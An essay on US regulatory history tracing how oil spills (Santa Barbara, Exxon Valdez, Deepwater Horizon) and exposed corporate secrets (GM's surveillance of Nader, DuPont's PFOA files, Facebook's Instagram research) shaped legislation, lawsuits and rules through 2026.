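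Much of this was under way before any oil reached the shore. According to a law-book chapter, *The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, a government task force had recommended an advisory council in June 1967, and House members had introduced bills to create one, but Congress did not act on them. Kershner, in *NEPA, the National Environmental Policy Act*, counts dozens of other environmental bills by 1967, though none set out a general policy. Senator Henry Jackson of Washington, who chaired the Senate's interior committee, wanted a comprehensive policy. Late in the Johnson administration, which ended eight days before the blowout, he arranged for a private foundation to pay an adviser, the political scientist Lynton Caldwell, according to a history by the Federal Highway Administration.

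*NEPA—Reform in Government Decisionmaking* (1972) reports that the bills that became the act reached the House on 17 February 1969 and the Senate a day later. That was about three weeks after the spill, too soon for the spill to have been the origin of the idea. It may still have helped these bills advance when earlier ones had not, and Jackson cited it as an example when he introduced his. A 1973 report from NIST, the federal standards agency, said that nobody quite knew what had changed the public's priorities, but called the Torrey Canyon and Santa Barbara spills "probably instrumental".

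The spill probably influenced the requirement for an environmental statement more than any other part of the bill. HistoryLink reports that Caldwell told a Senate hearing in 1969 that a declaration of policy would accomplish little unless its principles were impossible to ignore. Some of the bill's supporters shared this worry, and witnesses repeatedly brought up Santa Barbara, where the government had given assurances before the blowout that it had considered the environment and taken precautions. Requiring agencies to put their reasoning in writing was an obvious response to that failure.

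NEPA is a weaker example of a disaster defeating an industry than its reputation suggests, because industry hardly fought it. A Santa Barbara lawyer recalled that the bill attracted little opposition while Congress was writing it, because it seemed to require only a study. The Republican congressman Pete McCloskey, who helped lead the first Earth Day, said that it got "some impetus" from the spill but would never have passed if most members had foreseen its effects. Companies discovered those effects in court. In 1972 a federal appeals court held up a sale of leases off Louisiana because the government's environmental statement was inadequate. Environmental Law Reporter's *Gulf Oil v. Morton* (1974) summarises a 1973 case in which another appeals court cited NEPA as a further legal ground for suspending drilling off Santa Barbara.

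Oil companies did fight the bills that threatened their leases. Members of Congress introduced more than 20 bills on the Santa Barbara Channel alone. One, by the local congressman Charles Teague, would have banned drilling in a buffer zone that included the site of Platform A. Teague introduced it in 1968 and again 15 days before the blowout. The Interior Department opposed another, by Senator Alan Cranston, that would have stopped drilling until Congress had evidence of adequate safeguards. In 1970 Nixon asked Congress to cancel 20 leases. The industry objected strongly, while a county supervisor complained that those 20 contained little oil. Congress had enacted none of these bills by August 1970, eighteen months after the blowout, when Doumani and Price completed their chronology.

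### What the residents learned about power

Drilling stopped for less than eight weeks. The new Interior Secretary, Walter Hickel, first asked the companies to suspend work and then, on 7 February, ordered them to. On 21 March he issued stricter rules requiring more casing, daily instead of weekly tests of blowout preventers (the valves that seal a well in an emergency) and more inspections. On 2 April he let work resume on five leases, though 67 others remained closed. A presidential panel then advised Union to pump oil out of the damaged field as fast as possible, to relieve the pressure feeding the leaks. Residents had asked for the opposite, though the panel's advice may have been sound engineering. In December the Supreme Court refused to halt new platforms in the channel.

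The sociologist Harvey Molotch, who was teaching at the university in Santa Barbara at the time, treated the spill as a rare chance to see who held power and how they used it. In *Oil in Santa Barbara and Power in America* (1970), he concluded that existing institutions worked to undermine dissent and left few openings for real change. He also took the residents' reaction as evidence that people acquire radical left-wing views by experiencing the actual conditions of American society.

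The record supports much of this. When Nixon came to inspect the damage, his helicopter landed on a beach that crews had just cleaned, and the Secret Service kept several hundred demonstrators out of his sight. When the city sued, its lawyers struggled to find an expert witness because nearly everyone who understood offshore wells worked for the oil companies. They eventually found a former petroleum engineer and a geologist, who worked at different universities, and a retired driller who lived in the city. Culpepper's point about officials depending on an industry's expertise also applied in court. The companies settled for $9.4 million in July 1974, more than five years after the spill, and a lawyer for Union remembered the settlement as a very good deal for the companies.

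The political change Molotch described also lasted for a while. The Texas Observer (1975) found that the spill had pushed many citizens into environmental activism, and that a coalition of liberals and radicals had since won four of the seven seats in the city's government. The spill was probably only one cause, though, because the city also had a large student population during the Vietnam War.

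Molotch published in January 1970, three months before the first Earth Day. In that autumn's elections, environmental groups campaigned against twelve congressmen with poor environmental records, and seven of them lost. Forty years later, Molotch told Scientific American that the requirement to file an environmental statement was "a transformative thing that grew out of the oil spill". His pessimism about what the residents wanted most was justified. In 1974 the Interior Department approved a new development plan in the channel (BOEM 1974). Congress began to block new leasing off California only in the early 1980s, through conditions in spending bills that had to be renewed every year.

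### Exxon Valdez and the fourteen-year deadlock

One group of bills did make quick progress after Santa Barbara. In April 1969 the House voted 392 to 1 for a water-quality bill that dealt with oil pollution, and it became law the next year. Over the following years, as the political scientist Eisner (2014) shows, Congress added liability rules piecemeal for other kinds of oil transport. In 1973 it made the operators of the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and of the tankers that carried its oil, strictly liable, meaning they had to pay for a spill whether or not they had been careless. In 1974 it did the same for deepwater ports. Eisner also notes that in 1980, after the discovery of buried chemicals at Love Canal in New York State, Congress copied the oil-spill rules into the Superfund, a $1.6 billion programme for toxic waste, but did not extend the programme to oil.

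From 1975 Congress tried to replace the patchwork with a single oil-spill law, and for fourteen years it failed. The main dispute was over whether the federal law would override state laws. Several coastal states had set unlimited liability for spills in their own waters. Oil and shipping companies wanted a federal limit that would apply everywhere, and the House passed several such bills. Senators from coastal states, especially George Mitchell of Maine, refused to give up their states' laws, and environmental groups preferred no bill to one that weakened those laws. The Reagan and Bush administrations complicated matters by asking the Senate to ratify international agreements that would also have limited what the states could do.

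Each side had a version it would accept and could stop the other's, so the industry was not simply blocking a popular bill. The delay was much easier on the companies, however, because the general federal rules limited a shipowner's liability for clean-up to about $150 per gross ton, or roughly $14 million for a tanker of 95,000 tons. In 1986 Congress created a trust fund for oil spills but did not authorise anyone to spend money from it.

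The Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, on 24 March 1989. According to Lowry's course notes on Birkland's book, the accident mattered so much to groups that had argued about Alaskan oil for years because people thought of Alaska as an untouched frontier, and because the wreck vindicated environmentalists, who had worried about what oil would do there long before. The accident also showed that the existing arrangements for containing a spill did not work. Birkland thought that assigning blame mattered less than finding ways to avoid such accidents and limit the damage, since the underlying problem might be society's dependence on oil.

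The wreck broke the deadlock mainly because, after the pictures from Alaska, few members of Congress wanted to be seen protecting shipowners from state law. The House gave way on pre-emption. Mitchell, who had resisted the industry's version, had become Senate majority leader two months before the spill and now controlled the Senate's timetable. After the spill, a tanker ran aground off Rhode Island in June 1989, another fouled beaches in southern California in February 1990, and a third burned off Texas that June, while the House and Senate were still reconciling their bills. This fits the research that DeLeo and colleagues reviewed, in which several similar events create an opportunity for policy change more often than a single event does.

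President Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990, almost 17 months after the wreck. The act left state liability laws in force and raised the federal limit for large tankers to $1,200 per gross ton, about $114 million for a ship the size of the Exxon Valdez. It removed the limit in cases of gross negligence, finally let the government use the trust fund, and required new tankers to have double hulls. According to a Bowdoin College course website on the history of oil spills (2020), many of the act's rules, including those on ship construction and crews, responded directly to failures in Alaska. E&E News' *30 years later, Exxon Valdez's legacy still gushes* (2019) counted double hulls, larger Coast Guard operations and higher fines among the spill's lasting results.

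The industry also kept a ceiling on its federal liability, which for offshore drilling rigs was $75 million in damages on top of the cost of clean-up. Hardly anyone was thinking about drilling rigs in 1990. The spill did more damage to the industry's plans for new production. A Senate committee had approved a bill to open the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to drilling eight days before the wreck, but the bill went no further afterward.

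*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* compared how individual House members voted on risk laws before and after five disasters, including the Exxon Valdez, Love Canal and Three Mile Island. On average, members were less likely to support the bills connected with the disasters, which complicates the idea that the Exxon Valdez spill changed minds. A disaster may mostly change which bills reach the floor and on what terms, which would reconcile this finding with the 360–0 vote. By the final vote in August 1990, Congress had already settled the contested question, pre-emption. The opponents had lost by then, so the vote is weak evidence of what they believed.

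### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for the oil company BP about 41 miles off Louisiana, exploded and later sank. Eleven workers died. The well, nearly a mile below the surface, leaked for 87 days.

The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spill Legislation in the 111th Congress* counted at least 63 hearings in 18 committees and more than 150 proposals in response to Deepwater Horizon by November 2010. Congress passed three laws with provisions on oil spills, including one that let the Coast Guard draw larger advances from the oil spill trust fund created in 1986. None of the three set new safety standards for wells.

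The main attempt was the CLEAR Act, a 281-page bill that the House passed on 30 July. According to CBS News, it would have set federal standards for blowout preventers, well design and cementing, and required companies to submit a plan for the worst case before drilling. It passed by only 16 votes. Oil & Gas Journal's *Congress considering sweeping measures in aftermath of Deepwater Horizon incident* describes overwhelming Republican opposition, joined by some Democrats from oil states. BP had stopped the leak two weeks before the vote, and the story was no longer on the front pages.

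Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid had planned to bring up a broad energy bill before the August recess. When this looked hopeless, he turned to a narrower bill on spills, S. 3663. The Congressional Research Service compared its main provisions with those of the House bill. Petroleum News (2010) reported that Senate leaders soon gave up on that bill too, and lawmakers left for their recess. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Offshore oil* blamed oil companies' spending on lobbying and campaigns, and some states' dependence on the industry.

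The industry's allies also had an argument that sounded reasonable in public. When Democrats tried in May to raise the $75 million liability limit to $10 billion, opponents said that only the largest companies could afford to drill on those terms, so the change would drive smaller firms out of the Gulf and leave it to companies like BP. Swiss business associations had made a similar argument against the inheritance tax.

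Another obstacle was that the proposals already before Congress did not focus on drilling safety. The sponsors of the CLEAR Act had introduced it in 2009 to reform leasing and royalties, and added the safety rules after the explosion. In the Senate, supporters of a climate bill had been offering more offshore drilling in exchange for votes, and President Obama had announced an expansion of drilling three weeks before the accident. The spill ended that bargain and did not lead to a new one.

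The detailed proposal came late, from a national commission that Obama appointed. The House had voted 420 to 1 to give the commission the power to summon witnesses, but Senate Republicans blocked the measure. Kingdon's three streams never met, because the commission had not finished its investigation in the summer of 2010, when the public was angry and the Democrats held both chambers. It reported in January 2011, the month in which Republicans, who had opposed the CLEAR Act, took control of the House.

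In 2012 the former commissioners graded the results, giving the Obama administration a B, the industry a C+ and Congress a D, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says* (2012). Congress got its D for failing to "enact any legislation responding to the explosion and spill", and the liability limit was still $75 million. William Reilly, a Republican who had co-chaired the commission, praised BP's new attention to safety but told Insurance Journal (2012) that Congress's reaction was "very partisan and negative".

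Congress did pass the RESTORE Act in July 2012, which sent 80 per cent of the water pollution fines from the spill to the five Gulf states. Senators who would not vote for drilling rules readily voted for money for their own coast, an example of what Wilson called client politics.

### Rules that the next administration could rewrite

The Interior Department acted under its existing powers, without a new statute. Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. He also broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had both collected royalties from oil companies and policed their safety, and divided its work among separate bureaus. In October 2010 the department issued emergency rules on well design and blowout preventers and required companies to run formal safety programmes. In April 2016, six years after the explosion, it completed a longer rule on controlling wells.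 The industry stationed capping stacks in the Gulf, which had none in April 2010. These are heavy assemblies of valves that can close off a well after a blowout.

These changes were substantial, and Reilly thought both the department and the companies had improved. But because the department had made the rules on its own, it could also reverse them on its own. The Trump administration revised the well-control rule in 2019, giving companies more freedom over how to monitor wells from shore and dropping a plan for the government to approve the outside engineers who certify equipment. Ten years after the accident, the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2020) urged readers to look back at why the government had written such rules. The Biden administration restored some of the requirements in 2023, including a stricter standard for blowout preventers.

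Under the second Trump administration, federal policy shifted back towards offshore oil production. In April 2025 the Interior Department relaxed limits on pumping from several layers of rock through one well, raising the permitted pressure difference between them from 200 to 1,500 pounds per square inch. In July, Congress ordered at least 30 lease sales in the Gulf. In November the department proposed selling leases off California, where the last federal sale had been in 1984.

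Nothing comparable happened to the double-hull requirement of 1990. An administration would have needed Congress to pass a bill to remove it, and most of the world's tanker owners had already paid for double-hulled ships.

### What differed

Legislative work done before the spills explains part of the contrast. By 1989 Congress had worked on oil-spill liability for fourteen years, and members knew which clause divided them. Before the 1969 blowout, a senator had an adviser working on environmental policy. In 2010 nobody had a drilling-safety bill ready. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Teague's buffer-zone bill was also waiting in January 1969. It addressed the danger more directly than NEPA did, and it still failed.

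The economic weight of drilling helps to explain Teague's failure. After Santa Barbara and the Exxon Valdez, Congress passed laws that cost oil companies money or time, but none that required them to give up oil they had already leased. The federal government also had $603 million at stake in the channel. Alaska depended on oil at least as heavily as Louisiana did, but this didn't prevent the passage of the Oil Pollution Act, which made tankers safer without restricting drilling. It may even have helped that Alaska's fishermen had so much to lose. In the Gulf, the rules under discussion applied to drilling itself, and Salazar's halt to drilling put rig workers and their suppliers out of work. Louisiana politicians were soon talking more about the halt than about the spill.

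Party division separates 2010 from the earlier cases even more sharply. Republican presidents signed both earlier laws, and almost nobody in either party voted against them. By 2010 the parties disagreed about regulation in general, so Republicans who voted for the CLEAR Act would have been supporting the Democrats' programme. Birkland had seen the same pattern in the Three Mile Island case. The earlier successes may have partly caused this division, since some of the resistance to environmental law after the 1970s came from industries that had learned how statutes like NEPA could affect them.

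The evidence on clean-up and compensation is more ambiguous. BP agreed to a $20 billion fund for victims eight weeks after the explosion and said it would ignore the $75 million limit. Santa Barbara's settlement took far longer, and Exxon fought over punitive damages until 2008. BP's promise probably made changing the limit less urgent, though Congress had been stuck on the question before the fund existed. In Santa Barbara, anger continued after the beaches were clean. A university study covered by Time found that damage there was "much less than predicted" and that the area was recovering well, yet on the first anniversary of the spill hundreds of people blocked the wharf that served the platforms.

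While the well was still leaking, Molotch said he expected the Gulf spill to change less than Santa Barbara had. Almost everyone in Santa Barbara could see the oil in the channel because the city slopes up from the sea, whereas miles of marsh separate most people in Louisiana from open water. Santa Barbara had also depended less on oil than Louisiana and had more influential residents. His main reason was that the late 1960s had brought "almost a religious awakening" about the environment, and "something like that could only happen once", he told Scientific American.

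Existing law may explain some of the difference. In 1969 the United States had no general duty to study environmental harm and very little law on who should pay for a spill, so people sought a new statute. By 2010 it had laws covering both, and a regulator responsible for preventing blowouts. When that regulator failed, the government could reorganise it and open a criminal investigation of BP under laws already in force, and a member of Congress could say that the country needed better enforcement and no new law.

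## When a company's secrets come out: General Motors, PFAS chemicals and Facebook

An oil spill is sudden and easy to photograph, but many products do their harm slowly and in scattered places, and no single day of it would meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Car crashes killed about 47,000 Americans in 1965, a few at a time, yet the United States had no general safety standards for new cars. People who lived near a chemical plant developed cancers and thyroid disease, but people elsewhere develop these diseases too. In such cases the sudden event, if there is one, is often the news that the company had been hiding something.

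That news can change the argument in ways that more deaths might not. A company that knew of a danger can't claim that nobody could have foreseen it. Voters can follow a dispute about deceit more easily than one about engineering, and it gives them somebody to blame. Internal documents are also evidence in lawsuits. In American courts, a person who claims that a manufacturer failed to warn of a danger usually has to show that the manufacturer knew or should have known of it, and punitive damages usually require malice or a conscious disregard for safety. The best proof of what people inside the company knew and intended is often what they wrote to one another, as in the asbestos and tobacco cases.

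Congress passed a law within six months of the exposure of General Motors' secrets. Binding limits on PFAS chemicals came 23 years after DuPont's secrets were exposed. Five years after Facebook's were exposed, Congress had still not passed a law.

### The detectives who followed Ralph Nader

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He accused the car companies of putting style and power ahead of safety, and in the first chapter he argued that the Corvair, a compact car from General Motors (GM), was prone to spins and rollovers. The book got little attention at first, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022), an account of the congressional investigation. Nader was also an unpaid consultant to a Senate subcommittee that was looking into road safety under Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut, and he testified there on 10 February 1966.

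GM had hired private detectives to look into Nader's life. Nader later told the Academy of Achievement that they followed him to a Senate office building, where the police caught them. National History Day's *Controversy*, a student project, quotes a *New York Times* report that the detectives had asked about his "sex habits, political beliefs and attitudes toward Jews". GM called the inquiry "routine". According to Daugherty on History.com, the company said it had wanted to know whether Nader represented people who were suing over the Corvair. That was a fair question about a man advising a Senate subcommittee, but answering it did not require asking about his sex life.

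Ribicoff summoned GM's president, James Roche, to a hearing on 22 March. Roche said the company had hired the detectives without his knowledge and told the senators, "I want to apologize here and now", according to Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold*. At the end of the six-hour hearing, Roche consulted his lawyer, the former Kennedy aide Theodore Sorensen, and returned to the witness chair to apologise again. Ribicoff told Nader that the company had put him through the mill and found nothing wrong with him. Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* became a best-seller.

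The news that GM had sent detectives after its critic changed what people thought of the company's motives, though it revealed nothing about its cars. Nobody at the hearing produced a GM memo admitting that the Corvair was dangerous, and when the federal safety agency tested the early model a few years later, it found the handling no worse than that of comparable cars. But viewers could judge how GM had treated its critic, even though few of them could judge a rear suspension. Decades later, Time wrote that the affair "fostered the impression that GM wasn't interested in safety".

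Congress was already working on car safety before Roche's apology, so the affair alone did not put it on the agenda. President Johnson had asked for a traffic safety law, and the Senate Committee on Commerce's hearings on the bill, recorded in *Traffic safety* (1966), began on 16 March, six days before the apology. Johnson's draft allowed the government to set standards for new cars if it found the industry's own efforts inadequate, but the final law required it to set them. The Senate passed its version 76–0 in June and the House 371–0 in August. Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September, 171 days after Roche's apology.

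Nader told the Academy of Achievement that being followed by detectives "really outraged some members of Congress, and helped the legislation". The change from a power to a duty fits that account, since after March few legislators had a reason to give GM the benefit of the doubt. Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader's 'Sack of Detroit'* (2021) reports a much larger claim by the historian Lizabeth Cohen, who traced a whole wave of consumer activism to Nader's battle with the company, but the drug law of 1962 shows that the wave had started earlier.

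### What DuPont knew

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that repel water and grease. They break down so slowly that people call them "forever chemicals". DuPont used one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1998 Wilbur Tennant, a local farmer whose cattle were dying beside a DuPont landfill, called Robert Bilott, a Cincinnati lawyer whose firm usually defended chemical companies. Bilott sued DuPont in 1999. After he came across a mention of PFOA, he got a court order for all of DuPont's documents on it, and the company sent him more than 110,000 pages, some of them half a century old.

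He put them in order by date and found a record of the company's growing knowledge.

- In 1961 DuPont's own toxicologists found that PFOA enlarged the livers of animals, and they advised careful handling.
- In 1981 the manufacturer 3M, which supplied the chemical, reported eye defects in the offspring of rats that had swallowed it. DuPont then checked seven babies born to women who worked with PFOA, and two had defects of the eye or face.
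- In 1984 DuPont staff found PFOA in tap water from nearby communities.
- In 1991 the company set an internal guideline for drinking water of one part per billion. It found about three times that much in one local supply.

DuPont did not tell the residents. They could not have worked it out, because PFOA in water has no taste and the diseases it can cause have many other causes. In GM's case, everyone already knew that people died in cars, whereas the DuPont files revealed both the exposure and the company's knowledge of it.

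In March 2001 Bilott sent the government a 972-page letter, with the key documents attached, asking it to regulate PFOA. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused DuPont of withholding information that the law required it to report, and DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability. In 2006 the agency persuaded DuPont and seven other companies to phase out PFOA voluntarily by 2015. In 2016 it advised water systems to stay below 70 parts per trillion, but it could not enforce this advice.

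The courts got further, but slowly. Bilott's documents showed what DuPont knew, but a sick resident also had to show that PFOA could cause their particular disease, and the company's animal studies did not settle that question for people. In a class action for about 70,000 residents, the two sides agreed in 2004 that a panel of three independent epidemiologists would decide it and that neither side could contest the panel's answer. DuPont paid for the research, and about 69,000 people gave blood and medical histories. By 2012 the panel had found a probable link with six conditions, including kidney cancer, testicular cancer and thyroid disease. Individual suits could then go ahead, and in 2017, some sixteen years after Bilott received the files, DuPont and its spin-off Chemours settled about 3,500 of them for $671 million.

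### Why the water limits came only in 2024

DuPont had not broken a federal limit on PFOA in drinking water, because none existed. The chemical law of 1976 left tens of thousands of existing substances on the market without requiring new tests. Under the drinking water law, as Congress amended it in 1996, the EPA can set a limit for a new contaminant only after finding that the substance may harm health, that it occurs in public water systems often enough and at high enough levels to be a concern, and that a limit would offer a meaningful chance to reduce the risk. The EPA needed national sampling data for the second finding, and it collected that data for PFOA only in 2013–15. An internal DuPont memo could not replace any of these steps. PFAS were the first new contaminants the EPA regulated through this process.

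A limit on PFAS in tap water also puts the cost on water utilities, which have to buy filters, rather than on the companies that made the chemicals. The EPA estimated that cost at about $1.5 billion a year. The utilities had not caused the contamination, and their customers would pay the bills, so DuPont's bad reputation did little to weaken opposition to the limit. The manufacturers did pay a share through the courts. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay public water systems at least $10.3 billion, and DuPont and two related companies agreed to pay $1.185 billion.

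The Biden administration issued the limits in April 2024. They allow 4 parts per trillion of PFOA and of the related chemical PFOS, and 10 parts per trillion each of PFHxS, PFNA and GenX, according to the law firm Pillsbury. DuPont's 1991 internal guideline was 250 times the new PFOA limit. For mixtures, the rule uses a "hazard index". A utility divides the level of each chemical by a reference level, adds the results, and breaks the limit if the rounded total is above 1. The reference level for both PFHxS and PFNA is 10. Water with 8 parts per trillion of each therefore meets the two separate limits but breaks the mixture limit, because 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

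Industry groups and water utilities challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. In May 2025 the EPA, by then under the Trump administration, said it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS, give utilities until 2031 instead of 2029 to meet them, and drop the rest because it thought its predecessors had adopted them through an unlawful procedure. It asked the court to strike down those other limits. The judges refused in January 2026 (Snider, 2026, *Appeals court rebuffs EPA's bid to pull back PFAS drinking water limits*), and in March they refused to split off and pause that part of the case.

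On 18 May the agency therefore began the slower process of writing new rules, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* (2026). One proposal would rescind the limits on PFHxS, PFNA, GenX and the mixtures. The other would let each utility apply for two more years to meet the deadline, and a utility with more than 12 parts per trillion of PFOA or PFOS would have to take interim measures, according to Morgan Lewis' *EPA proposes two new rulemakings set to shape Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026). In June the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's PFAS Drinking Water Regulation* found that the proposals and the lawsuit had left utilities unsure which parts of the rule, if any, they would have to meet by 2029.

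Lee Zeldin, the EPA's administrator, defended the two surviving limits, on PFOA and PFOS, by saying that the science on those chemicals was some of the strongest, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Plan Would Revoke Limits on Four PFAS in Drinking Water*. The science is strong partly because Bilott's class action paid for much of the research on PFOA in people. American companies had also stopped making both chemicals. The plan would remove the limits on other substances, including GenX, which DuPont introduced to replace PFOA.

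### What Facebook's surveys found

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, secretly copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research before leaving the company in 2021. The *Wall Street Journal* published articles based on them that September, and on 5 October she testified to a Senate subcommittee. She asked for the kind of regulation that covers tobacco, cars and opioids, according to WHYY's *Whistleblower tells Congress Facebook products harm kids and democracy* (2021).

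The documents that attracted the most attention were surveys of teenagers who used Instagram, which Facebook owns. Science News Explores' *Did Facebook put Instagram profits ahead of teen safety?* explains that the survey first asked whether a teenager had a certain problem, such as poor sleep. Those who said yes were then asked whether Instagram made it better, made it worse or had no effect. Nearly a third of the girls who reported body-image problems thought Instagram had made them feel worse, as did one in six girls with eating or sleeping problems and one in eight who had thought about suicide.

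These percentages are of girls who already had the problem, a detail many reports left out. KQED's *'Repeatedly Misled the Public'*, for example, reported that 13.5 per cent of teenage girls said Instagram made thoughts of suicide worse. If 1,000 girls answered and 300 had body-image problems, a third of those 300 would be 100 girls, or only 10 per cent of everyone who answered.

Facebook immediately made this sort of objection. Its head of safety, Antigone Davis, told senators that the surveys were "not causal research", and that for most problems more teenagers felt Instagram had helped than felt it had hurt. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told investors that critics were using leaked documents selectively to create a false picture. Davis was right that the surveys were not causal research, since a girl who feels worse after using Instagram may be mistaken about the reason. But the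 company's own researchers had written that the answers "should not be ignored". Another executive, Neil Potts, told NPR that girls with body-image issues did report feeling worse (Romo, 2021). By then the company had paused its plan for a version of Instagram for under-13s.

The surveys were therefore weaker proof of harm than the DuPont files, but they were better as proof of deception, because Facebook had publicly played down what its staff were reporting internally.

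### A bill that each chamber passed in its own version

When Haugen testified, Congress had several bipartisan proposals on privacy, children and competition but had not agreed on which to pass. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) early in 2022. The Senate passed it 91–3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). In June 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, 267–117.

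The main difference is a clause called the duty of care. The Senate's KOSA would require companies to take reasonable care in designing features to prevent listed harms to minors, including eating disorders and suicide. Bernard (2026) explains in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* that the House replaced this with a requirement to keep "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on a different list, which omits several of the mental-health harms. Haugen's documents had been about those omitted harms. Blackburn called the House version "toothless", and Blumenthal called it "dead in the Senate".

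State law was another obstacle, as it had been in the fourteen-year dispute over oil spills. The House's first draft would have overridden state laws on the same subjects. The version that passed leaves stricter state laws in place, although critics feared the bill would still make it harder to sue companies over how they design their products. Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules* reported Senate talks about trading child-safety laws for limits on state regulation of artificial intelligence, which would give technology companies something they wanted in return for a bill they disliked.

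Some of the opposition came from civil liberties groups, which had no stake in Facebook's profits. They argued that a company facing a duty of care would remove lawful speech to be safe, and that it would end up checking everyone's age, making it harder to use the internet anonymously. Opponents of car safety rules in 1966 could not make a free-speech argument.

By August 2026 the Senate bill had 75 co-sponsors, and the Commerce Committee approved it without opposition. On 30 September Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. According to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*, 45 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to Congress in November urging it to pass the Senate's version.

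### What the states and the courts obtained

Several attorneys general had begun investigating after the 2021 newspaper reports, and in October 2023 a bipartisan group of 42 sued Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta. They accused it of designing addictive features, hiding what it knew about the harm, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Some of the evidence came from Haugen, according to Business Standard's *Engagement discontent*.

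All these suits had to get around Section 230, the part of a 1996 law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. In Los Angeles, lawyers for a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley attacked the design of the apps instead of the content. They showed the jury internal papers, one of which read "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had known their services could harm minors and had not adequately warned them. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reported that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and, because it also found "malice, oppression or fraud", another $3 million in punitive damages. The companies said they would appeal.

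New Mexico won larger sums from Meta. In March a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million after ruling that Meta had created a public nuisance, an old legal claim that states had once used mainly against people who blocked roads or polluted rivers. He also ordered limits on teenagers' use and on notifications, and told Meta to keep its AI chatbots from romantic conversations with children, which its own leaked rules had allowed (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026). He ruled that Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him from restricting the recommendation algorithm, endless scrolling or automatic video. The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, complained to Source NM that the legislature had not updated the state's consumer protection act since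 1970 (*New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws*, 2026).

Later that month Meta settled with 47 states, in the second week of a federal trial in California and before Zuckerberg was due to testify. It agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists the main changes to Meta's apps. Users under 18 will be limited to two hours a day and blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts these restrictions. The apps will not show how many "likes" a minor's post has received, and an independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's information. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, the two-hour limit falls to one hour and Meta pays more. Without that clause Meta would have risked losing young users to rivals with looser rules. A federal law would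 have solved that problem by binding all the companies.

The Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom told NPR that some of these changes would have been hard to achieve through legislation. She called the money "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow". Spread evenly, the payments come to $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. NPR reported that the judge approved the deal within hours, though *Biometric Update* still described it as subject to court approval in November.

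New Mexico stayed out of the settlement and went to trial over an earlier scandal. In 2018 a whistle-blower had revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken data from tens of millions of Facebook users. The jury found nearly 43.9 million violations of state law, which at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each came to $219.5 billion. On 21 October 2026 Judge Francis Mathew cut this to $25 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case*, he relied heavily on messages from Zuckerberg, who wrote in one that users "probably don't understand their current privacy settings". Meta said it would appeal, so the state may collect much less.

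The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, before Haugen came forward. She spoke to the European Parliament in November 2021, negotiators agreed on a text in April 2022, and the act became law that October. Each year the largest platforms must assess the risks their services create, including risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, reduce those risks, and pay outside auditors to check. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. In May 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against Meta over whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children. Britain had also published a draft of its Online Safety Act before the leak. It passed the act in 2023 and began to enforce the duties to protect children in July 2025. Haugen did not start either law, but she gave their supporters a good argument for child protection.

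### Why GM's case moved so much faster

People could understand the GM story in one evening, and it ended with an apology from the head of the company. Bilott needed 972 pages to lay out the PFAS case. Most Americans who know of it probably learned about it from a magazine article in 2016 or the film *Dark Waters* in 2019, when the chemical had been in the water for decades. The Facebook story had a simple headline, but the company could dispute the numbers behind it.

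Johnson's bill was also easier to accept than KOSA. Under the 1966 act, a federal standard replaced any different state standard on the same part of a car. This helped companies that sold one model in fifty states, and it gave drivers rules where there had been almost none. By 2026, when Congress was still debating federal rules on social media, many states already had laws or lawsuits of their own, so the same bargain would have taken something away from the people asking for protection. Having a bill ready when a scandal breaks seems to help only if the main opponents can accept some version of it.

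Lawsuits were slow in both of the later cases, but they did not depend on public attention. An industry can often wait for a policy window to close, but a court case continues after press coverage ends. However, a settlement binds only the companies that sign it, and judges have to work with existing laws.

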